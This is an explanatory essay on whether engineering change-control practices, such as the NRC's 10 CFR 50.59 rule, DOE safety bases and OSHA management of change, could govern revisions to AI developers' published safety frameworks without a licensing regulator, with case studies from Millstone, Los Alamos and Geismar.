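# Whether change control can work for AI safety policies without a licensing regulator

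## What are change control and AI safety frameworks?

An AI safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Change control is an older practice from engineering. Its rules separate changes to a safety arrangement that an operator may make alone from those that need someone else's approval, and they require records of both. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft manufacturers have such rules. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when and how to change their frameworks, and a developer that can do so is bound by its current framework only until it revises it.

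Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to commit in its framework, for example, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that document with a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The policy still includes some narrower promises, such as delaying a highly capable model until Anthropic can make a strong safety argument, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor is close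 behind. Even if this reasoning is persuasive, Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone outside the company before the change took effect.

### What a framework contains

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. California has done so with a statute, SB 53, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that developers can sign.

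AI safety frameworks go by various names but share the same core parts, which Zhu (2026) describes in *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change between versions. A framework defines capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. It commits the developer to evaluations, which test whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also specifies a consequence, usually that the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

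OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows the parts working together. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might reach this level, and ran more evaluations before concluding that it had. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" also needs them during development.

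If OpenAI changed "many well-protected systems" to "most well-protected systems", the same model with the same test results might fall below the threshold, and the heavier safeguards would no longer apply.

Many frameworks are looser than this example suggests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The more troubling finding for change control is that most developers write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about their biggest decisions, such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. A company will seldom need to revise such a commitment,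 because it can do almost anything without breaking it.

### Who writes and amends it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. Anthropic then publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log.

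OpenAI has a more elaborate procedure in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published it in May to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach. Under the section headed "Framework change management", any of several senior officers, or the internal Safety Advisory Group, may propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight". OpenAI publishes a change log with its justifications within 30 days.

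This is change control of a sort, since it separates material changes from the rest, sends the material ones to someone other than the proposer, and leaves a record. But OpenAI gives no criteria in that section for what counts as material and does not make clear whether either board could refuse an update. OpenAI may take outside advice, but it does not need any outsider's consent.

Developers often use these procedures. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a new kind of capability level in a note added to its framework announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold.

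Forbidding all such changes would be a mistake. Stelling and colleagues stress that frameworks have to prepare for abilities and risks that do not exist yet, so some early guesses will turn out wrong. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three to six months of accumulated model improvements. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing well. The change may have been sensible, but the company may also have been giving itself more room. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening. Anthropic supplied both, but the question is still hard to settle from outside because Anthropic itself judged the reason sufficient and gained from the change.

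Zhu mainly worries that a developer could revise a standard without anyone noticing. Nobody could then hold the developer to it, and an auditor who read only the current text would take every unannounced change as the new baseline. Better records would largely solve this problem, but they would not give anyone the right to reject a change.

### How change control works

Suppose a factory has a pressure vessel with a relief valve that opens at 10 bar. The valve wears out, and the maintenance crew wants to replace it. The factory keeps a baseline, which is the recorded description it compares changes against. The baseline includes the valve's type and setting, and the calculation that shows the vessel will hold.

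If the new valve is the same type and has the same setting, the baseline is still accurate. The crew installs the valve and records the replacement.

Now suppose the production manager wants a valve that opens at 11 bar, because the old one vents too often and interrupts work. The higher setting may be perfectly safe, but it uses up some of the margin in the safety calculation, so someone else has to review the change before the crew starts work. To tell the two cases apart, the crew only has to decide whether the change affects something the safety calculation relied on, not whether the higher setting is a bad idea. They can decide this quickly, and a second person can check their answer.

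The records matter because small changes add up. Raising the setting by a quarter of a bar might look trivial every time somebody proposes it, but after eight such changes the valve opens at 12 bar, and no one has ever decided that 12 bar was acceptable. Reviewers who compare the eighth proposal with a fixed baseline see a rise of two bar, while reviewers who compare it with the previous revision see only another quarter.

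The person who approves a change can be a senior engineer at the same factory, but in some industries the approval must come from a public authority whose power over the operator rests on a license. A license is a legal permission without which an activity is forbidden, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. The best-known license-based rule for sorting changes is 10 CFR 50.59, which determines which changes US nuclear plants can make without the regulator's prior approval. No authority licenses AI developers to build or release their models.

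A licensing regulator typically contributes five things to change control, and an arrangement can have some of them but not others.

- An approved baseline is one that an outside authority has reviewed and accepted. A baseline that nobody outside has accepted is still a useful record, but it records only what the operator last decided.
- A sorting test is the set of criteria that decide whether a change needs prior approval. The operator normally applies the test itself, so the criteria have to be clear enough for an outsider to check the result later.
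- Prior approval is consent from an outside authority before a change takes effect. Telling the authority afterwards does not count, however promptly the operator does it.
- Inspection power is a legal right to enter, see records and question staff without the operator's consent. An auditor whom the company invites may see just as much, but the company can stop inviting the auditor.
- Stopping power is legal authority to halt an activity or take a product off the market. A fine is weaker, since a rich operator can pay it and carry on.

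### Two positions on the missing license

One view, the collapse claim, is that very little of change control survives without a license. In the factory, the sorting test works because it refers to something outside the production manager's control. Without a license there is no approved baseline, so the company measures each change against a document it wrote and can rewrite. There is no regulator to ask, so a finding that a change "needs approval" has no effect. The company also loses nothing by sorting a change wrongly, because it has no license to be withdrawn. On this view the sorting test becomes a formality. A developer could adopt all the terms of change control and fill in the forms conscientiously, and still produce only a record of its own decisions.

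The claim that change control collapses without a licensing regulator also has a psychological side, which may be the stronger one. An operator sorts most changes without anyone watching. It is presumably honest about borderline cases because it knows an inspector could find the file two years later and the plant could lose its permission to run.

The functional claim is that a license is one way of supplying the same five functions, and that each can be supplied separately. A legislature could require an agency to review and accept a company's safety document without making the whole business illegal in the meantime. It could require consent for only a short list of changes. Separate statutes could give inspectors a right of entry or let an agency withdraw a product from the market. Contracts, insurers and outside auditors might also supply some of the functions. If this is right, checking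 which functions somebody already supplies is more useful than asking whether AI developers have a license.

Both claims have weaknesses. The functional claim depends on the pieces still working when they are introduced separately. Prior approval without inspection power, for instance, relies on operators to report changes they would rather not report. The claim could also succeed only on a technicality, because a legislature that supplied all five functions at full strength and forbade release without approval would have created a license under another name. The collapse claim needs a reason why the license itself is essential, since the sorting test would be just as ineffective under a license that nobody inspects or enforces. Evidence that operators in some unlicensed industry routinely sort their changes honestly would also weaken the collapse claim.

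A similar disagreement appears throughout the wider literature on borrowing from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The review is not about change control, but it covers the familiar doubts that AI is software and hard to monitor, that private firms dominate it, and that it changes faster than institutions do. Several of the reviewed proposals respond by combining functions from different existing bodies, which is close to the functional claim. Hatz partly supports both sides, concluding that a comparison can be worth making even when the policy does not transfer, because we can learn from why it fails.

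Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is likely through third parties that decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies might perform some of these functions voluntarily until such a system is in place.

### A plant and a document

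Another difficulty, separate from licensing, is that change control at a factory governs the design of a physical thing, whereas at an AI developer it would govern a policy document.

A new valve changes how the vessel behaves as soon as the crew fits it, but new wording in a framework has no effect until someone at the company acts on it. The company can also change what it does without changing the wording. In its policy on chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, says the specifics may change, and commits to publishing updates in its periodic risk reports. It can therefore swap one safeguard for another without revising the policy, as long as the new one is "equally or more robust". That is quite a sensible test for sorting changes, but Anthropic applies it to itself. Change control that covered only the document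 would miss every change of this kind.

AI safety frameworks can also be less precise than the factory's baseline, which contains numbers. Anthropic has moved away from listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, though it acknowledges that people's ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. It is much harder to show that a company has departed from such an argument than to show that a factory has departed from 10 bar.

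A sorting test may still work for written policies. Zhu treats a change to a commitment as material if it alters any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "must" to "may" is material under this scheme, but fixing a typo is not. Anthropic's July 2026 revision corrected typos and redefined the threshold for AI systems that automate research. It also narrowed the group that receives fully unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. By Zhu's criteria, the typo corrections would not need approval, while the other two edits would go to an approver. Both may well be improvements, but the approver would have to judge that, as with the relief valve.

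## What does the license contribute to change control at a nuclear plant?

At a US nuclear plant, the outside approver is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Its rule for sorting changes, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), dates from 1962 and applies only to companies that hold a license. The government publishes the current text online in the eCFR.

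The baseline is the final safety analysis report, which a company must write and get through the NRC's review before it receives a license to run a reactor. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must be able to withstand, and the calculations that show it can. Once licensed, the operator keeps the report up to date and checks each proposed change against the updated version.

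### How an operator sorts a change

Operators first screen out changes that do not affect anything the safety analysis relies on. A change needs a full evaluation only if it affects a design function (a job that some part of the plant has to do), how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

Most operators follow NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The final draft, NEI (2000), contains many examples. A rupture disk is a plate that bursts at a set pressure to protect the equipment behind it. If a crew replaces the disk's bolts with equally strong ones made of a different material, the disk still bursts at the same pressure, so the operator can screen the change out without a full evaluation. But if the safety analysis report describes a valve as locked closed, the operator can't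 remove the lock without a full evaluation, even if the valve stays closed.

Some changes need an evaluation even though they look purely administrative. In another of NEI's examples, a plant moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so its staff make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The plant's safety analysis assumes that staff on their rounds would find a burst high-pressure pipe within four hours, which is no longer true under the new schedule.

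The operator then compares the change with eight criteria. It needs the NRC's approval first if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report has already analyzed;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident that the report has already analyzed;
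4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report has not analyzed;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report has not analyzed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses.

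A change that meets even one criterion must go to the NRC for review. The operator can't offset one criterion against another, for example by arguing that a more frequent accident would now do less harm. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), which is guidance for the agency's inspectors, extends this principle to unrelated modifications, so an operator may not avoid review of a change that reduces safety by bundling it with one that adds safety.

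The regulator approves a change by amending the license. The operator also needs an amendment for any change that conflicts with the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the license itself, whatever the eight criteria show. The application is public, and people whose interests the amendment may affect can request a hearing.

The operator has to obtain the amendment before it implements the change. When the NRC last rewrote the rule, utilities complained that large modifications can take years to install and that waiting for approval before starting work was too restrictive. The NRC agreed in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) that an operator could install and test a modification while it waited, as long as the installation and testing did not themselves need approval. The operator does this at its own risk, since the NRC may still refuse to let it use the modification.

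If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator can make it without NRC approval. The operator must write an evaluation explaining why the change did not need a license amendment, and the NRC does not consider a checklist sufficient. Someone else at the company must be able to review the reasoning without consulting the person who wrote it. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of each of these changes and a summary of its evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

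Operators approve most changes themselves. Many of these changes are never reported to the NRC, because the 24-month report omits those the operator screened out at the start. An operator that wanted to avoid attention would therefore do best to cheat at the screening stage. In reply to a comment on this point, the NRC said that its inspection procedures also cover screened-out changes.

### When is an increase "more than minimal"?

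The first four criteria would mean little if every operator could define "minimal" for itself, so NEI sets numerical limits. An operator that calculates the frequency of an accident can generally make changes that raise it by up to 10 percent without approval. The rule for the consequences of an accident is more elaborate and shows most clearly what the sorting test depends on.

The measure of consequences is radiation dose, in units called rem. Let *D* be the dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident, *D′* the dose after the proposed change, *L* the limit in the regulations, and *G* a guideline, often lower, that the NRC has set for that kind of accident. The increase is minimal if both of these hold:

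*D′ − D ≤ 0.1 × (L − D)*

*D′ ≤ G*

The change may raise the dose by at most a tenth of the remaining margin below the limit, and the new dose may not exceed the guideline. There is a small exception for increases of about 0.1 rem.

NEI applies this to an accident during the handling of nuclear fuel. The limit for a person at the edge of the site is 300 rem to the thyroid, and the guideline is 75 rem. Suppose plant A calculates a dose of 50 rem, and a proposed change would raise it to 70 rem. A tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit is 0.1 × (300 − 50) = 25 rem. The increase is 20 rem, and 70 rem is below the guideline, so plant A can make the change without approval.

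Plant B's calculated dose is 25 rem, and its change would raise that to 65 rem. The 40 rem increase is more than 27.5 rem, a tenth of the room left below the limit, so plant B needs approval.

Plant B would end up with a lower dose than plant A, yet only plant B needs the NRC's approval. This is because the rule requires approval for changes that take a plant too far from the analysis behind its license, whether or not they are dangerous. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, describes the rule as a threshold for approval "rather than a safety or acceptability test".

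The calculation needs a limit to determine the remaining room, a tenth of which is allowed, and a current dose to measure the increase. The operator, not the NRC, calculates the current dose, so the method of calculation matters. Suppose plant B switched to a less conservative method and got 50 rem for the modified plant instead of 65. The increase would then be 25 rem, which is within the allowance, even though the modification would be the same. The eighth criterion prevents this by letting an operator change a method on its own only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose.

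This protection may weaken. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes a 2026 proposal that would let operators make some method changes without the NRC review previously required, if they adopt an acceptable program for validating their methods.

The NRC endorsed NEI's guidance in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) and again in the 2021 revision, but cautioned both times that an example may not fit every plant. The dose formula above comes from NEI's February 2000 draft and also appears in the NRC's 2001 guidance for inspectors.

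The baseline moves as the operator makes changes. Under 50.59, the safety analysis report includes the changes made since its last update, so each new allowance is calculated from the latest dose. In another of NEI's examples, a change to the ventilation system would raise the dose to people in the control room from 4 rem to 4.5, where the limit is 5. The operator can add only a tenth of the remaining margin, or 0.1 rem, without approval, so this change needs approval. But if an operator made seven separate changes over the years and each used its full allowance, the dose would reach 4.52 rem and none of the changes would need approval under this formula.

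This is the same drift as with the factory's relief valve, but here it slows down because each allowance is smaller than the last, and the dose never reaches 5. A limit that the operator cannot move contains the drift. The nearest equivalent in an AI safety framework is a capability threshold, which the developer can move.

### Rules for written plans

An AI safety framework is more like a nuclear plant's written plans than its pipes and valves. The NRC also controls changes to those plans, without using a dose formula.

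Emergency plans are the clearest example. 10 CFR 50.54(q) has long governed changes to them, and § 53.1565, part of a newer set of licensing rules, includes almost the same test. An operator may change its emergency plan without NRC approval only if it performs and keeps an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets NRC standards. Section 53.1565 defines a reduction in effectiveness as a change that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function. For instance, to replace its warning sirens with phone alerts, a plant would have to show that it could still warn the people nearby.

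A change that reduces the effectiveness of the emergency program requires a license amendment. Operators can make other changes without one but have to report them within 30 days, far sooner than under 50.59. People with no direct responsibility for carrying out the program also have to review all of it at least once every 24 months.

Quality assurance programs, which describe how an operator checks its own work, are even closer to AI frameworks because the test for changes concerns the operator's promises. The operator can revise the program description on its own as long as the revision does not reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted. Section 53.1565 lists some edits that do not count as reductions, such as correcting spelling, replacing specific job titles with generic ones, and reorganizing departments if the people responsible for quality assurance keep enough authority and enough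 independence from cost and schedule.

Anthropic's promise that a replacement safeguard will be "equally or more robust" sets a similar test, but Anthropic sets the baseline itself. A nuclear operator compares its new text with commitments the NRC has accepted, so it can't quietly lower a commitment and then compare later edits with the lower version.

These rules show that change control can work on prose, but some of the approval they require is weaker than it sounds. An operator that wants to reduce its quality assurance commitments has to submit the change with its reasons and get approval before acting. But § 53.1565 treats the change as accepted when the NRC accepts it in writing or 60 days after submission, whichever comes first, so a busy regulator could approve a reduction by doing nothing. Operators that want to weaken their emergency or security plans have to wait for a license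 amendment, which has no such deadline.

### What went wrong at Millstone

During refueling, nuclear plant operators move fuel from the reactor into a storage pool, where water carries away the heat it still gives off. At Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the safety analysis assumed that a normal refueling would put only about a third of the fuel into the pool. The staff had routinely moved all of it for years without a license amendment covering this. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, began objecting in 1992 and eventually took his complaint to the NRC. According to Thompson, the discovery in 1995 that the plant had refueled outside its design basis led to questions about the whole system of letting operators approve their own changes.

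By the spring of 1996, all three Millstone reactors had shut down. The NRC left their licenses in place but required the owner, Northeast Utilities, to show that each reactor matched its licensing documents before restarting it. The commissioners reserved the final decision for themselves. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, while the company closed Unit 1 permanently. In December 1997, the NRC also proposed a fine of $2.1 million, the largest in its history at the time, but the owner must have lost far more money from two years without electricity to sell.

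Millstone had a license throughout, and the NRC could use all five functions of a licensing regulator. The license was therefore not enough to keep the plant's practice in line with its safety analysis.

Thompson's paper describes weaknesses that the NRC found when it later reviewed 50.59. The NRC required operators to update their safety analysis reports, but neither the operators nor the agency had made sure that the updates included all the new analyses. Operators could then change some parts of their plants without applying the sorting test, because those parts were missing from the baseline. NRC staff also held that operators could not delete material they considered unimportant from the reports unless the plant or its procedures had changed, but no established policy covered the question.

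The sorting test had problems too. Before 1999, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". NRC staff took this to require approval even when it was only uncertain whether the probability had gone up. But the industry's guidance sometimes allowed doses above those in the safety analysis report without approval. The staff concluded that this guidance conflicted with the rule and that operators who followed it could face enforcement.

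None of these weaknesses had much to do with the license. A poor baseline and an ambiguous test would cause the same trouble in an unlicensed industry, and the NRC fixed them mostly by writing clearer rules. In 1999, it dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", its name for a change that needed approval. The term had led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. The NRC also added definitions and split compound criteria into separate ones.

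More surprisingly, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to allow minimal increases in risk without approval. This gave operators slightly more freedom, even though it followed a scandal about an operator that had done too much on its own. The decision makes sense if the problem was confusion about which changes needed approval, since an operator can more reliably follow a looser rule it understands than a strict one it disputes.

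One staff proposal from this period would be especially useful for AI. If an operator finds that its plant no longer matches the safety analysis report and does not fix the mismatch at the first available opportunity, the staff would treat the delay as a change, which the operator would have to evaluate like any other. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not avoid change control by departing from its framework without revising it, at least once someone had found the discrepancy.

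### What the license itself adds

Suppose the NRC had been able to inspect Millstone and demand an accurate safety analysis report, but running a reactor had not required a license. Galatis could still have compared the company's practice with the report and complained, and inspectors could still have confirmed that he was right.

If the NRC could only have issued fines, Northeast Utilities could have kept its reactors running while it argued about the safety analysis. Because the reactors needed a license, the NRC could keep them shut down until the company satisfied it, so delay hurt the company rather than the regulator. This is probably the license's most important contribution to enforcement, and it does not require anyone to prove that an accident was likely.

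The license also lets the regulator respond in proportion to a violation. Because the regulator can block a restart, it doesn't need to treat every violation as an emergency. Thompson explains that if a plant was found running with a condition that needed approval, NRC staff would not normally make it shut down. The operator would have to establish that all the necessary equipment worked and apply for an amendment within days. But if the plant was already shut down, the staff would not let it restart until the operator had fixed the condition or obtained approval.

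Revocation seems to matter much less. In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant began to restart two years later. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stayed shut from 2002 to 2004 after workers found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the top of the reactor vessel. Both plants needed the NRC's agreement to restart, but neither lost its license, and it is hard to name a US power reactor that has lost one over safety violations.

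This weakens the part of the collapse claim that says operators sort changes honestly because they might otherwise lose their permission to run. The realistic threat to them is a long shutdown. Operators may accept a long shutdown only because the NRC could do something worse, but that would mainly be an order to stop, which a legislature can authorize separately from licensing.

It is also hard to know how much, if any, of the operators' honesty comes from fear. Thompson writes that NRC staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that operators evaluated under 50.59. Inspections also showed that evaluations had improved since operators began using voluntary industry guidance. This is encouraging evidence for letting companies sort their own changes, but it comes from the agency that ran the system, and all these operators knew that inspectors might read their files.

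The license may be harder to replace at the beginning, when it creates the baseline that every later use of the sorting test relies on. A company can't earn anything from a reactor until the NRC has accepted its safety analysis, so it has a strong reason to write a thorough one and answer the reviewers' questions. The NRC also settles the methods and limits before the company has a running plant to protect. The resulting analysis can still be wrong, and regulators can accept things they should have questioned, as aviation regulators did when they certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

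AI developers are already selling their models, so a regulator that asked one of them for a safety analysis today would have much less leverage. The company could submit something vague and keep selling while the two sides discussed it. To get a baseline as good as a nuclear plant's, the regulator would need to impose some other consequence for a poor submission. It might control the company through something other than a license, as the US Energy Department does with the contractors that run its own nuclear facilities.

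## How does change control work in industries without an operating license?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns most of the sites where the country has built and maintained its nuclear weapons, and pays private contractors to run them. The NRC does not license most of these sites, so DOE regulates the contractors itself, using the power it has from owning the sites and paying the contractors.

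Chemical plants are a harder test of the collapse claim because private companies own them. The main American and European rules on chemical accidents don't require these companies to hold a license, and the two sets of rules differ greatly in how much the regulator has to do.

### Energy Department nuclear facilities

The department's rule for its nuclear facilities is 10 CFR Part 830. The baseline is the "safety basis", which the department must approve. It includes the contractor's analysis of possible accidents and the controls it relies on to prevent them. In its policy on safety bases, which CustomsMobile reprints, the department explains that it checks the quality of the documents during approval and then concentrates its enforcement on whether the contractor works within them. The contractor doesn't face penalties over the approved documents unless the information behind them was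 incomplete or inaccurate, which gives it a good reason to be candid before approval.

DOE's test for changes resembles 10 CFR 50.59 and still uses the term "unreviewed safety question", which the NRC dropped in 1999. A change raises such a question if, for instance, it could make an accident in the analysis more likely, or could cause a kind of accident that the analysis doesn't cover. Under DOE's *Unreviewed Safety Question Process*, the contractor needs approval before it takes any action that involves such a question. It can make other changes without approval, and it sends the department a summary each year.

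Contractors also need approval for the procedure they use to sort changes. According to PocketLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, the contractor for a new facility must submit this procedure early enough for the department to approve it in its initial safety evaluation. This approach might suit AI developers, which revise their frameworks often, because an authority could examine a developer's sorting procedure once and then spot-check the results instead of reading every edit in advance.

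The rule also covers errors discovered in the baseline when nobody has proposed a change. Under FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, a contractor that learns its safety analysis may be inadequate must put the facility in a safe condition, notify the department and determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question. It must submit its evaluation before lifting any restrictions it has imposed. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it discovered that its tests had underestimated what a model could do. The reasoning behind its safeguards might no longer hold, even though its framework had not changed.

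The version of the rule in GPO (2011) also required the contractor to submit each year either an updated safety analysis for approval or a letter stating that nothing had changed. Small changes can still add up, but an outsider sees their combined effect once a year. DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) later amended the rule, including the process for unreviewed safety questions.

These arrangements provide all five functions without a license, but they still depend on someone noticing that a change matters. In 2012, Los Alamos National Laboratory revised its instructions for packing certain radioactive waste and specified an organic absorbent, although its specialists had recommended an inorganic one. Workers began using a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. In February 2014, a drum burst at the department's underground repository in New Mexico, which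 then accepted no new waste for about three years. "Organic" and "inorganic" differ by two letters, so a rule that exempts typo corrections needs a reviewer who can tell which corrections affect safety.

The department cut the laboratory contractor's fee for that year by more than $50 million. Later, after other problems, it put the contract up for competition. A customer can therefore punish a contractor severely without taking away a license. But the department also wants its facilities to produce things, so it has a conflict of interest that the NRC does not. Congress responded to this concern in 1988 by creating an independent safety board for the department's nuclear weapons facilities. The board can investigate and make recommendations but can't give orders.

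A government could put similar terms into a contract for AI services. However, a developer that disliked the terms could turn down the contract and sell to other customers, whereas a contractor at Los Alamos can't run the laboratory for anyone else.

### US chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, doesn't license chemical companies. Its 1992 rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to processes that involve large amounts of toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. The employer must compile its own baseline, which includes the design basis of the relief systems and the safe limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. It must also analyze the hazards and update this analysis at least every five years. OSHA doesn't have to accept any of these documents before the employer can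 operate.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement "which satisfies the design specification". In the factory example, a new relief valve that opens at 10 bar is a replacement in kind, while one that opens at 11 bar is not. For other changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process, the employer needs a written management-of-change procedure. Before any such change, the procedure has to address:

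- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the time period necessary for the change;
- who has to authorize it.

The employer then updates its safety information and trains the affected workers before restarting the process. If the change alters the safety information, then before bringing in dangerous chemicals the employer must also confirm that the change went through the management-of-change procedure.

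This test is much simpler than the NRC's eight criteria, and a maintenance crew can apply it quickly. But it only determines whether a change needs an internal review. The employer never has to ask OSHA for approval, however dangerous the change is. The rule also lets the employer decide how senior the approver must be and how much extra risk is acceptable, so a plant manager could approve his own proposal if the company's procedure allowed it.

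Workers provide some of the missing scrutiny, because the employer has to consult them about the hazard analysis and give them access to it. The employer must also audit its own compliance at least every three years, but the rule does not require an outside auditor.

OSHA's main strength is its power to inspect. Its inspectors can enter a plant, examine records and question workers in private. If the employer refuses, OSHA can ask a court for a warrant. When it finds a violation, it issues a citation with a deadline for correcting it, and usually proposes a fine. In January 2025, OSHA raised the maximum fine to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, but a large plant can lose more than the higher amount by shutting down for a day.

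Fines can add up when there are many violations. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company paid $21 million and agreed to correct the problems. In 2009, OSHA found that BP had not corrected all of them and proposed another $87 million in fines, of which BP agreed to pay $50.6 million in 2010. These were record penalties, but BP could afford them, and the first had not been enough to make it correct all the problems.

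OSHA generally can't shut down a process without asking a federal court for an order, even if its inspectors find an imminent danger. An employer that contests a citation in good faith doesn't have to correct the violation until the case is over. Unlike the owner of Millstone, a chemical company can keep producing while it argues with its regulator.

### The explosion at Geismar

Williams, an energy company, ran a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that made ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns had two reboilers, heat exchangers that boil the liquid at the bottom of a column. In 2001, Williams installed valves so that it could run one reboiler and keep the other as a spare. The relief valve that protected both reboilers was on the column, so when workers closed the new valves on the spare, they also cut the spare off from the relief valve.

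This was clearly not a replacement in kind, and Williams did carry out a management-of-change review. However, it completed the review only after it had begun operating the plant with the valves, and the reviewers missed the hazard. A team that analyzed the plant's hazards in 2006 noticed the problem and recommended locking valves open to keep the reboilers connected to the relief valve. Williams marked the recommendation complete after doing this only for the reboiler in use.

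By June 2013, the spare reboiler had been idle for more than a year, and liquid propane had collected inside it unnoticed. A supervisor investigating a drop in performance opened the valves that sent hot water through the spare. The propane expanded with no outlet for the pressure, and the reboiler ruptured within about three minutes. The explosion and fire killed two workers, and 167 other people reported injuries.

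The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue rules or fines, published its findings in 2016. It criticized the review of the new valves, the incomplete response to the 2006 recommendation, and the lack of a procedure for the work the supervisor was doing. OSHA had proposed fines of $99,000.

OSHA's system lacked prior approval. Its rule already required Williams to finish its review before making the change, but nobody outside the company could keep the plant shut until the review was done. Under a test like the NRC's, the change would probably have gone to the regulator, since it created a new way for the reboiler to fail. Inspection might also have worked, since the valves were in place for 12 years, but no inspector got the problem fixed. OSHA also has only six months to issue a citation, so by the time an inspector finds a badly reviewed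 change, it may be too late to cite the employer for the review.

The Board has also found companies that didn't recognize a change at all. In a 2001 bulletin on management of change, it described an accident at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A storm had cut the power and left a drum partly full of hot oil residue, which the crew couldn't cool with water as usual. Supervisors let the drum stand for more than a day and then had workers open it. The contents were still hot enough to ignite in air, and the fire killed six people. The Board recommended that companies use their management-of-change procedures for abnormal situations and departures from normal operation, not only for planned modifications. AI developers could make the same mistake if they reviewed edits to a framework but not one-off exceptions to it.

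These cases show that a company can go through the steps of change control and still miss an obvious hazard, as the collapse claim predicts. They don't show that self-approval usually fails, because the Board investigates accidents and rarely sees the thousands of changes that companies review properly.

### Major-hazard sites in Europe

The EU's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town near a chemical plant that released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, divides sites into two tiers by how much of each dangerous substance they hold. Britain applies almost the same rules through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which it kept after leaving the EU.

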